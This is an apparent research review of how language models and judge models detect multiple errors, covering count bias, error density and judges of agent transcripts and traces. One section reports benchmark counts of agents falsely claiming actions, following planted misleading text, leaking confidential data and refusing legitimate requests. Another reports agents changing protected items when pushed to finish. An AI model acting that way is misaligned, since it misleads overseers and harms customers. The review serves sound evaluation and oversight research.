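GPT-4.1's misses also tended to fall in the same files. When the only constraint was a load limit and each file had ten errors, it found every error in 13 of 20 files. If it had found each error independently of the others, it would have done so in about five. When delivery times were added, it found every error in only two of 20.

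The type of error affected recall far more than the number of errors did. In problems with delivery times or distance limits, GPT-4.1 found over 95% of format errors but none of the errors in the delivery times or distance limits. The published tables do not show whether the mix of types stayed constant as the researchers added errors. The mix may have changed because a file has only a few section headings to delete but dozens of customers whose details can be wrong. If the extra errors were mostly of the harder types, recall would have fallen even if density had no effect. This is less of a concern for the load-only problems, where GPT-4.1 found most errors of both kinds and its recall still fell by 10 to 12 points.

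Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, but only with ten errors per file. The results were similar, but it is unknown whether the decline was equally steep for those models.

### Where the term "count bias" comes from

The code researchers borrowed the term "count bias" from Xu and colleagues, whose SATA-Bench consists of "select all that apply" questions. Of the 27 models tested, 25 selected too few options on average, and the shortfall grew with the number of correct options. Xu and colleagues suggest that models learn this from training and tests in which each question has a single right answer.

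Other differences between the questions may also contribute to the growing shortfall. Questions on law and biomedicine average more than five correct options out of 15, while questions from the other four sources average fewer than three. Questions with many correct answers therefore also tend to cover specialised subjects and have more wrong options.

To look for the cause, Xu and colleagues gave three of the models different instructions and averaged the results:

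| Instruction | Exact match | Precision | Mean count error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.0% | 84.6% | −0.25 |
| Examine each option in turn | 30.5% | 86.3% | −0.64 |
| Average number of correct options in the whole test | 27.3% | 76.2% | −0.40 |
| Number of correct options in this question | 54.0% | 83.3% | −0.08 |

Checking each option separately made the shortfall worse, which suggests that the models were too strict about what to accept, not that they stopped before reaching the last option.

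Giving the models the exact number of correct answers raised exact match by 21 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that models can often identify individual correct answers but not how many there are. However, part of the gain arises because the number rules out most wrong combinations, which would help even a model with no count bias. A question with six options and at least two correct ones has 57 possible combinations, but only 15 if exactly two are correct.

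Telling a model the correct number of errors helps much less when the search is open. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. Without a hint, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 2.8 too few. When the prompt stated the true number, GPT-5.4's average count was almost exactly right, but the score for how well its findings matched the answer key stayed at 0.20. When the prompt gave a number that was two too high, GPT-5.4 reported exactly that number for every passage. Gemini's count hardly changed with any of the hints.

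In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one. When told there were six, it repeated its correct finding and added five others, four of them about spaces before punctuation. Yang treats these spaces as invented, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reported similar ones in another passage, so they may have been in the text the models received. If so, some of GPT-5.4's apparent over-reporting was correct.

Either way, Gemini's shortfall and GPT-5.4's surplus show that count bias can go in both directions.

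### Why recall might fall

In *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, each with five seeded errors. Most of the errors it missed were probably ones it could not easily recognise. It made an average of 9.3 findings per item, so it did not stop short of five, but it found only 2.6 of the five errors, and most of its other findings matched nothing in the key. A second review in a fresh session found about 18% of the errors that the first had missed. It should have found about half of them if the first review had missed errors at random. These results are hard to reconcile with the most intuitive explanation, that a model finds a few errors and then stops looking. *Beyond Single Bugs*, which tested earlier models, describes them as effectively "giving up" in this way.

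The routing study tests more directly whether the model stops early. After GPT-4.1 reported its findings, the researchers repaired the file accordingly and asked again. If finding the first errors had made the model stop, removing them should have helped it find the rest. On the second attempt it found 60% of the remaining errors in load-only problems, but only 4% in problems with delivery times. Averaged over eight problem types, recall rose from 66.4% to 69.5%. When GPT-4.1 instead criticised and revised its own answer, with no repairs to the file, recall rose to 70.0%. The gain seems to have come from a second look rather than from having fewer errors in the file, although the revision method may have involved more than one extra look.

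Long inputs can also make errors harder to find. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, a 2026 test on financial documents, divides each document into three parts and reports that models found errors in the middle part least often. But length cannot explain most of the decline in the two density experiments. At every density, the code files were between 7,500 and 10,000 tokens long before errors were added, and the routing files had a fixed number of locations. Length could still contribute indirectly if a single flaw tends to go in a prominent place and nine flaws have to spread into less prominent ones.

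Errors may also interfere with one another. A missing section heading in a routing file can make it unclear what the numbers below it mean, and therefore whether they are wrong. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues allowed several errors at the same location, GPT-4.1's recall fell by 1.5 to 9 points in all seven problem types they tried. This is some evidence that neighbouring errors interfere. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on scientific papers, where the errors were further apart, how blatant the other errors were had no measurable effect on detection.

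Denser inputs may contain harder errors, and these experiments do less to rule out this explanation than any other. In the code test, each flaw in a file has to be of a different type. To produce one flaw, Qwen2.5-32B needs only one suitable type, but to produce nine it needs more than a third of the listed types, including some that fit the file badly. Flaws of those types may be so slight that they barely count as flaws.

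Models have the same problem with real bugs. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, a 2025 study of Java programs, reports that when a file from a real project had three or more faulty lines, models located all of them less than 10% of the time, even with ten attempts. But a bug that spans several lines is often more complicated than a bug on one line, so the number of lines is not the only difference.

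A model may also have a habit of writing answers of a certain length. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the models that wrote more comments caught more of the 100 planted errors:

| Model | Comments | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 200 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (thinking) | 227 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 310 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 512 | 71 |

Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Claude Opus 4.6 but wrote fewer comments and caught fewer errors. This is consistent with a habitual response length limiting how many errors a model reports, though a model that notices more problems will also write more comments. Some tools deliberately limit their comments, such as those in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* that give only five to ten per paper.

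On the routing problems, GPT-4.1 missed errors because it had difficulty identifying them, not because of a habit of keeping lists to a certain length. In files with 50 locations and 15 errors, it reported 61% of the errors without a program and about 90% when it first wrote and ran one to check the file, so it was evidently able to write a long enough list.

Harder errors probably explain much of the measured decline in recall, particularly in the code test. Error density itself could plausibly lower recall too, since recall also fell on the simplest routing problems, but no experiment has yet isolated this effect.

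### Newer models

The models in the density experiments, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, are old by the standards of late 2026. No published test seems to vary the number of errors for the strongest current models. Litvak's planted errors average ten per paper and Song's items have five errors each, so neither shows how recall changes with density.

The closest evidence comes from images. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to count the letter T in pictures that also contained many Ls. With one to four Ts, GPT-5.5 was right 99.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 96.7%, and neither tended to undercount. People who find one target often miss the next, but these results suggest the models may not share this weakness.

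Four targets may be too few to reveal a decline. In *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?*, an October 2026 test, models counted the objects in pictures, mostly between one and 12. Averaged over all models, the count was about one too high when a picture had no objects and too low when it had four or more, and the shortfall grew with the number of objects. Counting objects is also much easier than checking rules, because a missing receipt can't be recognised at a glance the way a T can. The 48-point fall in Llama's recall on C is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform, and these image tests are not much better.

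### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would test the same violation alone and alongside others. For the expense ledger, a researcher could choose nine violations that do not affect each other and confirm each with a validator. They would then make nine copies of the ledger with one violation each, and a tenth with all nine. If a model finds the wrong total in record 7 equally often with or without the other eight violations, density does not affect how often it finds that error. If this holds for all nine, the decline in earlier tests probably came from harder errors.

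If recall does fall in the full copy, further versions can show why:

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Shuffle the order of the records | The misses move to whichever violations now come last |
| Long input | Add clean records | Recall falls although the violations are the same |
| Interference | Place violations close together or far apart | Recall is lower when they are close |
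| Answer-length habit | Ask for a fixed number of findings, such as 5, 10 or 20, ranked by confidence | Longer lists recover the missing violations |

Longer lists will also contain more false findings, so the last comparison has to count those too.

With 100 ledgers, the basic comparison takes 1,000 checks per model and produces 900 pairs of results. Each pair compares how the model does on a violation when it appears alone and when it appears with others. A program can make and verify every copy, so a researcher could repeat the experiment whenever a new model is released.

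## Conversations and agent runs with several faults

An AI agent that answers customers can break a rule in any reply, and one that works through dozens of steps can go wrong at any step. A single transcript may therefore contain several violations, often far apart and sometimes connected. For example, an agent that gives a wrong refund deadline in its second reply may repeat it in its sixth. Reading every transcript is expensive, so companies increasingly use a judge model, a language model that reads the transcript and reports what went wrong. If the judge reports only one of four violations, the company will fix only that one, and the other three can recur with later customers.

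### Service conversations with seeded violations

Yang and colleagues built CompliBench, published in April 2026, to test judge models on this task. It has 318 simulated conversations: 85 with an airline, 111 with a healthcare company and 122 with an insurer. Some guidelines apply throughout a conversation, such as showing empathy. Others are steps in a workflow, such as booking a flight, and others apply only under a condition, such as transferring customers who ask for a human. The judge has to name the guideline that governs each of the agent's replies and decide whether the reply violates it.

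A program seeded the violations by replacing 30% of the workflow steps in the agent's instructions with altered versions. Half the time, it also replaced one conditional guideline. The agent followed these instructions while a simulated customer steered the conversation towards the altered parts.

Yang and colleagues report an average of 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations per conversation. The turns seem to include the customer's messages, which leaves about nine agent replies to judge. The published percentages for most models fit a total of 830 violating replies in 306 conversations, or 2.7 per conversation. This is lower than the reported 3.7, perhaps because some altered guidelines never came up.

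The test has three scores:

- **Violation detection** is the share of violating replies that the judge flags. A flag counts even if the judge names the wrong guideline.
- **Guideline accuracy** covers only compliant replies. The judge must name the right guideline and find no violation.
- **Conversation accuracy** is the share of conversations in which the judge gets both the guideline and the verdict right for every reply.

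These are the ranges across the three industries for some of the models:

| Judge | Violation detection | Guideline accuracy | Conversation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 78–87% | 21–39% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87–93% | 73–79% | 18–26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26–32% | 44–49% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on this task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

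Kimi K2.5 flagged more of the violating replies than GPT-5 did in every industry, but it judged fewer whole conversations correctly. A low conversation score is therefore weak evidence that a judge misses violations.

For example, the airline conversations averaged about 5.7 compliant replies and 2.2 violating ones, and GPT-5 judged 91.7% of the compliant ones correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all the compliant replies right in only about 61% of conversations, so its conversation accuracy could be no higher than that even if it diagnosed every violation perfectly.

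None of the scores measures how often a judge names the right guideline for a violating reply, which a company needs to know to correct its agent. The detection rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary violations, because Yang and colleagues kept only violations that another judge model had missed.

### Wrong guidelines and missed violations

Yang and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors by hand:

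| Error | On compliant replies | On violating replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong guideline or workflow phase | 119 | 180 |
| Accepted a breach as good enough | 0 | 41 |
| Ignored important evidence | 19 | 33 |
| Applied a guideline too strictly | 25 | 0 |
| Made a mistake in a chain of reasoning | 25 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the conversation or guideline | 12 | 1 |
| Raised some other false alarm | 8 | 0 |
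| Total | 208 | 256 |

Choosing the wrong guideline is the most common error for both kinds of reply, but on a compliant reply the verdict may still be right. In one insurance conversation, the agent transferred a customer to a human and then said a polite goodbye. GPT-5 correctly found no violation, but it attributed the goodbye to the guideline on transfers instead of the one on ending calls. The whole conversation counted as wrong, although a manager looking only for violations would still have had the right answer.

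A judge that chooses the wrong guideline for a violating reply can miss the violation, because it may match the reply to a phase of the workflow where that reply is acceptable. All 256 errors in the right-hand column are missed violations, the only errors the detection score counts. In an average run, GPT-5 failed to flag about 159 of the 830 violating replies (19%), so the 256 reviewed errors must come from more than one run.

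Yang and colleagues conclude that judges are too strict with compliant replies and too lenient with violating ones. Much of this pattern is guaranteed by the scoring, because a judge cannot be too lenient with a reply that breaks no rule, and can only make a detection error on a violating reply by letting it pass. To show whether GPT-5 is too strict or too lenient overall, researchers would have to report how often it flags compliant replies separately from how often it names the wrong guideline.

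Some of GPT-5's supposed errors are also debatable, because an early violation can affect later replies. In one healthcare conversation, the original guidelines let customers choose a channel for upload links, but the agent's altered instructions led it to announce that it would send them all through the current call. When the agent later offered to send a link "to this call channel", GPT-5 reported a violation. The answer key lists that reply as compliant, on the grounds that the earlier reply had already settled the channel. But GPT-5 was checking against the original guidelines, and the customer still had no choice. Researchers could reasonably count one violation or two here, as they could when two broken rules in the expense ledger share a cause.

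### A small judge trained for the task

Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,400 examples from simulated airline conversations, with reasoning written by GPT-5. Training raised Qwen3-8B's conversation accuracy from 1–2% to 39–51%. The trained model beat GPT-5 on violation detection and conversation accuracy in all three industries, including the two absent from its training, but GPT-5 remained better on compliant replies.

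The trained model did not beat Gemini 3 Pro overall. Gemini got more conversations right in healthcare and insurance. The trained model led on airline conversations (51.5% against 49.1%), but with only about 85 conversations, that difference could easily be due to chance.

General training in judging text seems to do little to help models find violations. Developers mostly train reward models to score single answers. Yang and colleagues tested nine of these models, and the best flagged only about half of the violating replies.

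The trained model's results may not carry over to real conversations. The same process produced its training examples and the test, so the model could learn how that process alters guidelines and labels replies. A set of real conversations in which people had marked every violation would be a better test, but expensive to make.

### Several errors in one agent run

For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people marked errors by hand in 148 traces, which are records of AI agents at work. Some traces come from agents that searched the web to answer questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Others come from an agent that fixed software bugs from SWE-bench, a coding test. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one piece of work, such as a call to a language model or a tool.

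Four annotators found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace. They labeled each error with its span, its level of impact and one of about 20 types, such as an invented fact or a badly formatted tool call. Annotating and checking a trace took about two hours. The agents made these errors themselves, but for the coding traces the researchers added instructions, such as limits on output length, to make errors more likely.

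The annotations may not include every error. Reviewers changed the labels of only 5% to 6% of the spans they checked, but they started from the first annotator's labels, which makes it easier to overlook errors that the first annotator missed. *AgentCompass* (2025), which describes a system for diagnosing agent errors, used the test partly to look for valid errors that the annotators had missed. The test also cannot provide a useful false-alarm rate, because only four of the 148 traces have no annotated error.

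TRAIL's main scores measure how well a model identifies the type of each error, its location, and both together. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a combined score of 18.3% on the web-search traces and 5.0% on the coding traces. The coding traces average about 617,000 tokens by OpenAI's tokenizer, which was too long for three of the eight models to process.

### Newer results and a doubtful score

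In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the test in May 2026. They work at Deepchecks, a company whose own evaluation system uses GPT-5.4 to judge each span separately and to check the whole run for problems such as repeated tool calls. A language model then translates the findings into TRAIL's error types.

In the table, "type" is an F1 score averaged over error types, with more weight for common ones. As a baseline, the last row shows how a program that marks every span as faulty would score, calculated from the number of spans with errors.

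| Judge | Web search: type | Location | Both | Coding: type | Location | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepchecks system with GPT-5.4 | 0.55 | 82.3% | 61.6% | 0.70 | 86.0% | 63.8% |
| AgentCompass | 0.31 | 65.7% | 23.9% | 0.23 | 25.0% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.39 | 54.6% | 18.3% | 0.15 | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 29.2% | 14.6% | 0.50 | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.35 | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0.41 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
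| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 25.9% | 8.7% | 0.33 | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| Marking every span | – | 39% | – | – | 19% | – |

GPT-5.4 did far better when it judged one span at a time than when it read the whole trace at once. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the evaluation method limits the results more than the model does. The comparison probably understates the practical advantage of their system, since 6% to 9% of the web-search traces and 23% to 29% of the coding traces were also too long for the three newer models.

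However, it is unclear whether the location score reflects missed errors. Madvil and colleagues define it as the share of reported error spans that match an annotated one. This is precision, so missed errors do not lower it. The combined score has the same problem. Only the score for error types penalises missed errors, and it does not depend on location.

By that definition, the three newer models did worse than a program that marks every span, which is hard to believe of models that were reading the traces. They may have marked spans close to the right ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which reduces TRAIL to a search for one faulty step per trace, reports that GPT-4o came within two steps of the target in 18% of traces but never chose it exactly. Or the scoring program may actually divide by the number of annotated errors, which would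 make the score a form of recall and favor systems that flag many spans. Knowing how many errors each judge reported would help show which explanation is right.

Inconsistent labels may also lower the scores. In one trace, an agent made the same mistake in four steps when it called a tool for scrolling down a page. The annotators marked the tool's span in two of the steps and the language model's span in the other two. In their prompt, Deshpande and colleagues tell judges to find every error but to mark only the first instance of most kinds. A judge that followed the second instruction would report this mistake once, while the answer key lists it four times.

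The Deepchecks system's two levels of checking suit different errors. In another trace, an agent failed to find two measurements from a video and made them up. The annotators listed four problems: a badly formatted tool call, the invented figures, irrelevant searches and repeated attempts. Judging individual spans exposed the first two and judging the whole run exposed the last three, so finding all four required both levels. This is one chosen example, though, and Madvil and colleagues do not report how often the combined system finds every error in a trace.

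There seem to be no published TRAIL results for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Tests with one decisive fault

Many other tests have only one correct answer per failed run. In *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, the system names the responsible agent, the earliest decisive step and one type of error for each failed run. It ranks the steps by their words and short strings of characters, then classifies the error from the text of the top-ranked step. It uses simple statistical models instead of a language model.

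| Test | Failed runs | Average steps per run | Right step, random choice | Right step, RecordRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257, seeded errors | 6 | 31.1% | 88.5% |
| CatchBench | 126, natural errors | 9 | 11.9% | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant | 218, natural errors | 27 | 8.7% | 27.1% |

Natural errors were much harder to locate than seeded ones. Longer runs and fewer training examples explain some of the difference, but the seeded errors may also leave traces in the wording. When Duan and colleagues removed the task descriptions and masked the content words, the system still found the right step in 86.8% of the runs with seeded errors, so it must have relied largely on something other than what the agents were discussing.

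The format suits a developer who wants to know where to start a repair. It also gives some idea of how other events in a run interfere with diagnosis. Duan and colleagues' classifier correctly identified the agent, step and error type together in 77.5% of runs when it read only the chosen step, and in 69.3% when it read the whole run, with the same choice of step and agent in both cases.

But this format cannot measure completeness. If the expense ledger were a failed run, the answer key might list only Diaz's approval of Diaz's own claim. A model that noticed only that violation would get full marks, and a model that found all five could not report the other four. Allowing several guesses doesn't change this. The three steps RecordRoute ranked highest included the annotated fault in 77.8% of CatchBench runs, but that figure doesn't show whether the other two steps were also faulty.

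A run can fail for several independent reasons, so correcting the decisive fault may only expose the next one. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) acknowledges that long runs often contain several errors, but its test still scores whether a method finds one critical failure. Its own method found that failure in 34.1% of cases on average. Such a low score is hard to interpret, because a model that chose a different real error would be marked wrong.

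### Counting runs or counting violations

The counting rule also matters when researchers measure how agents behave. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models on 41 office tasks in a simulated company, running each task three times per model. The tasks tempted agents to misbehave, for example by disclosing a confidential score to a customer. Of the 2,304 runs that produced a usable answer, 918 (40%) contained at least one violation. The rate ranged from 22% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to 55% for Kimi K3.

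A run counts once in these figures, however many violations it contains. In one task, the agent has to raise a support ticket's priority, add a note and post a notice, but the system refuses all three changes. An agent that falsely reports one of them as done gets the same score as one that falsely reports all three.

This rule gives a useful measure of how often a model misbehaves on tasks of this kind. It also avoids arguments about whether an agent that sends the same confidential score twice has committed one violation or two, and it keeps one disastrous run from dominating the results. To produce this rate, a judge only needs to detect whether each run contains a violation.

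The share of runs with at least one violation does not show how many violations a model commits. If one model commits one violation in each of 40 runs out of 100, and another commits five in each of 40, both have a rate of 40%, but the first has committed 40 violations and the second 200. The rate also depends on the length of the task. An agent with a 2% chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps, would break at least one rule in about 33% of 20-step runs and 87% of 100-step runs.

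The mix of violations is uncertain for the same reason. Sadon and colleagues list six classes:

| Class | Runs |
|---|---|
| False claim about an action or record | 290 |
| Followed misleading text planted in the records | 266 |
| Sent sensitive data to the wrong audience | 249 |
| Made an unsupported promise | 93 |
| Acted against a stated policy | 13 |
| Refused a legitimate request | 7 |

The counts add up to exactly 918, so each run must belong to only one class. A run in which the agent believed a planted message and then made a false claim about its own actions would be counted in only one of those classes. False claims are the largest class, but the order of the top three could change if runs could be counted in more than one. Runs with several kinds of violation may be uncommon, since most tasks contain one main temptation, but the published counts don't show whether they are.

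Some violating runs may also be missing from the 918. A program first flagged runs that matched patterns of misconduct defined for each task, and people then read only those runs. They could reject false alarms but could not catch violations the program had missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs would show how many violations the patterns miss.

Counting each run once loses less information when a task has only one rule to break. In *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), each task with a rule has one protected item, such as a payment that lacks an approval, and a program checks whether the agent changed it. Instructions and reminders to finish the task raised the average violation rate of 12 open-weight models from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document. The design suits that comparison well, but it ignores the size of a violation when the protected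 item is a group. For example, an agent that writes to one person on a do-not-contact list gets the same score as an agent that writes to everyone on it.

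## Finding more violations and estimating how many remain

A company that needs a fuller list than one model produces in one reading can write programs for some of the rules, break the task into smaller questions, repeat the check or add a different model. Each option may add false findings or require more computation or staff time. Even all of them together may miss some violations, so the company also needs to estimate how many remain, and it has no answer key to count against.

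### Rules that a program can check

A short program could find all five violations in the expense ledger, because the four rules only compare numbers, names and dates. Most rulebooks also contain rules that need judgement. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (Ozaki, September 2026) measures how well a program can check a manuscript against a real rulebook, the author instructions of the journal *Biophysics and Physicobiology*. The test uses an invented manuscript of 2,832 words with 40 seeded violations, and the clean input is a corrected copy.

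The program is 220 lines of text patterns and arithmetic. Seventeen open-weight models that fit on a desktop workstation also checked the manuscript, and Qwen3.5 122B did best.

| Checker | Violations found (of 40) | False findings on the clean copy | Time | Memory for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 31 | 0 | under 0.1 s | none |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 36 | 1 | 722 s | 81 GB |
| Both lists merged | 40 | 1 | 722 s | 81 GB |

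The program and the model found 27 of the violations in common. The program alone found four, and the model alone found nine. Ozaki calculated the merged result from the two separate lists and did not run the program and the model as one system. In a real system, someone would have to remove duplicates, and showing the program's findings to the model could change what the model reports.

Finding the four violations that the model missed takes only counting or comparison. They include a 134-word caption where the limit is 100 words, and citations in round brackets where the journal requires square ones. In another, the text cites Table 2 but never Table 1, so the tables are not numbered in the order of citation. The program found this by comparing two lists of numbers, but all 62 combinations of model, prompt and settings missed it. Twelve of the 62 found no violations at all, so the misses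 by the other 50 are more informative.

Ozaki judged that only four of the nine violations the program missed require someone to interpret the text. Better software could probably find the other five by reading the page layout, looking up a journal's abbreviation or checking which section a statement is in.

The program's score may be too high because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the program as well as the manuscript and chose the violations, with Ozaki reviewing its work. A program written before anyone had seen the manuscript might find fewer violations. The model's 36 is also the best result from many combinations, picked after the test, and the test included no leading commercial model.

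Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, similarly found that a program and a language model each caught faults in scientific data that the other missed. Half of 280 small tables contained a seeded fault. A program based on the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and no clean ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, which read each table four times, flagged 65 faulty tables and four clean ones. Together they flagged 112 faulty tables. The model helped most with faults that are visible only by comparing columns. For example, it flagged a table that gave an average radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres, which is impossible. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows.

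Programs can also miss serious errors. In another of Dong's tests, a program compared the numbers in scientific reports with the files they came from. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their files, but none of the 25 in which the report and its files contained the same wrong number. The model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result itself. It also flagged 12 of 74 clean reports, although Dong later concluded that constructing the test had introduced real defects into eight of those 12.

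A model can also write the program. On the delivery-planning problems, GPT-4.1 found far more errors with a program it wrote than by reading the files.

### Smaller questions and itemised answers

For the remaining rules, the user can ask the model for a verdict on each rule as well as an overall verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) contains a typical pair of prompts. The short one asks only whether an AI's response breaks any rule in a set. The longer one tells the model to give a verdict on each rule and to answer "yes" overall if any rule gets a "yes". A model that follows the longer prompt can't stop at the first violation, and the user gets a list of verdicts to work from.

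Asking about each rule in a separate query goes further, but checking four rules on each of ten ledger records would take 40 queries instead of one. False findings also add up across queries. If each query had an independent 2% chance of producing one, 55% of clean ledgers would get at least one false finding.

Ozaki asked models to find violations in three ways: with an open question requesting every violation, with a checklist that divided the journal's rules into eight areas within a single query, and with a separate query for each area. Of the 14 models tested with both the open question and the checklist, nine found more violations with the checklist, two found fewer and three found none either way. Qwen3.8 27B found 33 violations with the checklist, up from 29, in slightly less time, and Qwen3.6 27B found 30, up from 23, in slightly more.

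The separate queries had mixed results. One version of Qwen3.6 35B found 26 violations with the open question and 32 with eight queries. A less compressed version found 30 with the checklist but 27 with eight queries. In the repeated runs on the clean copy, no way of asking produced more than two false findings. Structured prompts can also prevent breakdowns. One small model answered the open question by repeating a single finding 358 times and found four violations in 37 minutes, but with the checklist it found 19 in under three minutes.

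Splitting the input into sections can hide violations that span them. A model that sees one ledger record at a time can't notice that two claims use the same receipt. It may also flag a section for omitting what belongs in other sections. Dong observed this when GPT-5.6 Terra checked single steps of longer scientific programs. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct steps in at least one of eight readings, sometimes because a step did not solve the whole problem. A prompt that presented the step as the task reduced that share to 36.0%, but the share of faulty steps that the model flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

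Itemised answers matter for events as well as rules. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether models could reconstruct a staged attack on a computer network from its logs. Programs first condensed the logs into short summaries. The researchers then prompted the model to list each attack step separately with its time, instead of writing a narrative. They had compiled a timeline of 26 steps by hand and divided it into three windows of about five minutes.

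| Model | Recall | First window (11 steps) | Second (8) | Third (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58% | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Every step the models listed was real. Cadet and colleagues chose the itemised prompt so that they could match each step to the timeline. They give no results for a narrative prompt, so it is unclear how much the itemised prompt contributed to the 96% recall. The abstract still gives a recall of 82%, apparently from an earlier version of the experiment. Even with the itemised prompt, GPT-5-mini found only two of the 11 steps in the busiest window.

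The short windows probably helped. When Claude Sonnet 4 received the full 15 minutes at once, its recall fell from 96% to 62%. Some of the data no longer fitted in the prompt, and the model began to summarise steps instead of listing them. Using three windows requires three queries instead of one.

Adding worked examples to the prompt is less dependable. In FinRule-Bench's detailed tables, examples with causes and counterfactuals helped some models and hurt others.

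### Repeated readings by one model

A model's answers vary, so a second reading may catch violations the first missed. Dong measured this on short Python functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written. All passed the visible tests, but 110 failed a larger hidden set. An auditing model read those 110 and another 150 that passed both sets. A function counted as flagged if at least one reading reported a fault serious enough to block it.

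| Auditor | Faulty functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Three model families, 20 readings in all | 48.2% | 36.0% |

A single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the faulty functions on average. If the readings had been independent and the faults equally hard to find, eight readings together would have flagged about 60%. They flagged half that because they tended to miss the same faults. The eighth reading still added nearly two percentage points.

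False alarms are a serious problem when faults are rare. Among 1,000 functions with 50 faulty ones like these, eight readings would flag about 15 faulty functions and 152 correct ones, and would take eight times as much computation as one reading. The test also measures only whether a function gets flagged, not whether repeated readings list more of the faults within it. Unclear specifications may explain some of the misses. The first three model families missed 57 of the faulty functions in every reading. For 44 of these, two model judges agreed that the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests required.

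Repeating a run helps little if the answers barely vary. At a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, one of Dong's Claude auditors changed its verdict on only three of the 110 faulty functions. Ozaki ran 15 combinations at this setting with three random seeds each, and 12 got the same score every time.

Two changes that need no extra readings had large effects in Dong's tests. The first was to count the model's minor findings as well as its serious ones. Over eight readings, this raised the share of faulty functions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged from about 4% to 59.1%, and the share of correct functions it flagged from 3.3% to 34.0%. The second was to add a single instruction to look for what the visible tests do not cover, which raised the number of faulty functions flagged in one reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. False alarms also seemed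 to rise, by 12.5 percentage points, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

A model can combine several reviews into one report instead of keeping every finding from each. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested this on proposed changes to real software, using reviews from either one model or several. The paper reports that F1 rose by up to 43.67%. Recall improved more than precision, and false findings remained the main weakness.

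Each reading should probably take place in a separate conversation. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work twice in the conversation that had produced it. Average recall fell from 28.3% in the first review to 22.7% in the second, and precision fell from 26.2% to 21.0%.

### Adding a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?*, from October 2026, keeps the number of reviews at two in its main comparison and varies the reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. The reviewers saw only the finished item.

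| Reviewers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The last row leaves out one item because a review of it failed. On the same 145 errors, the mixed pair found 82 (56.6%), and its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews could be due to chance. Adding GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped mostly because it was better at reviewing these items, not because it was a different model.

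The size of the benefit also depends on which runs are compared. Three reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison includes the one that found 56. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The scoring program may have undercounted Claude's findings, because it searched for Korean keywords and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

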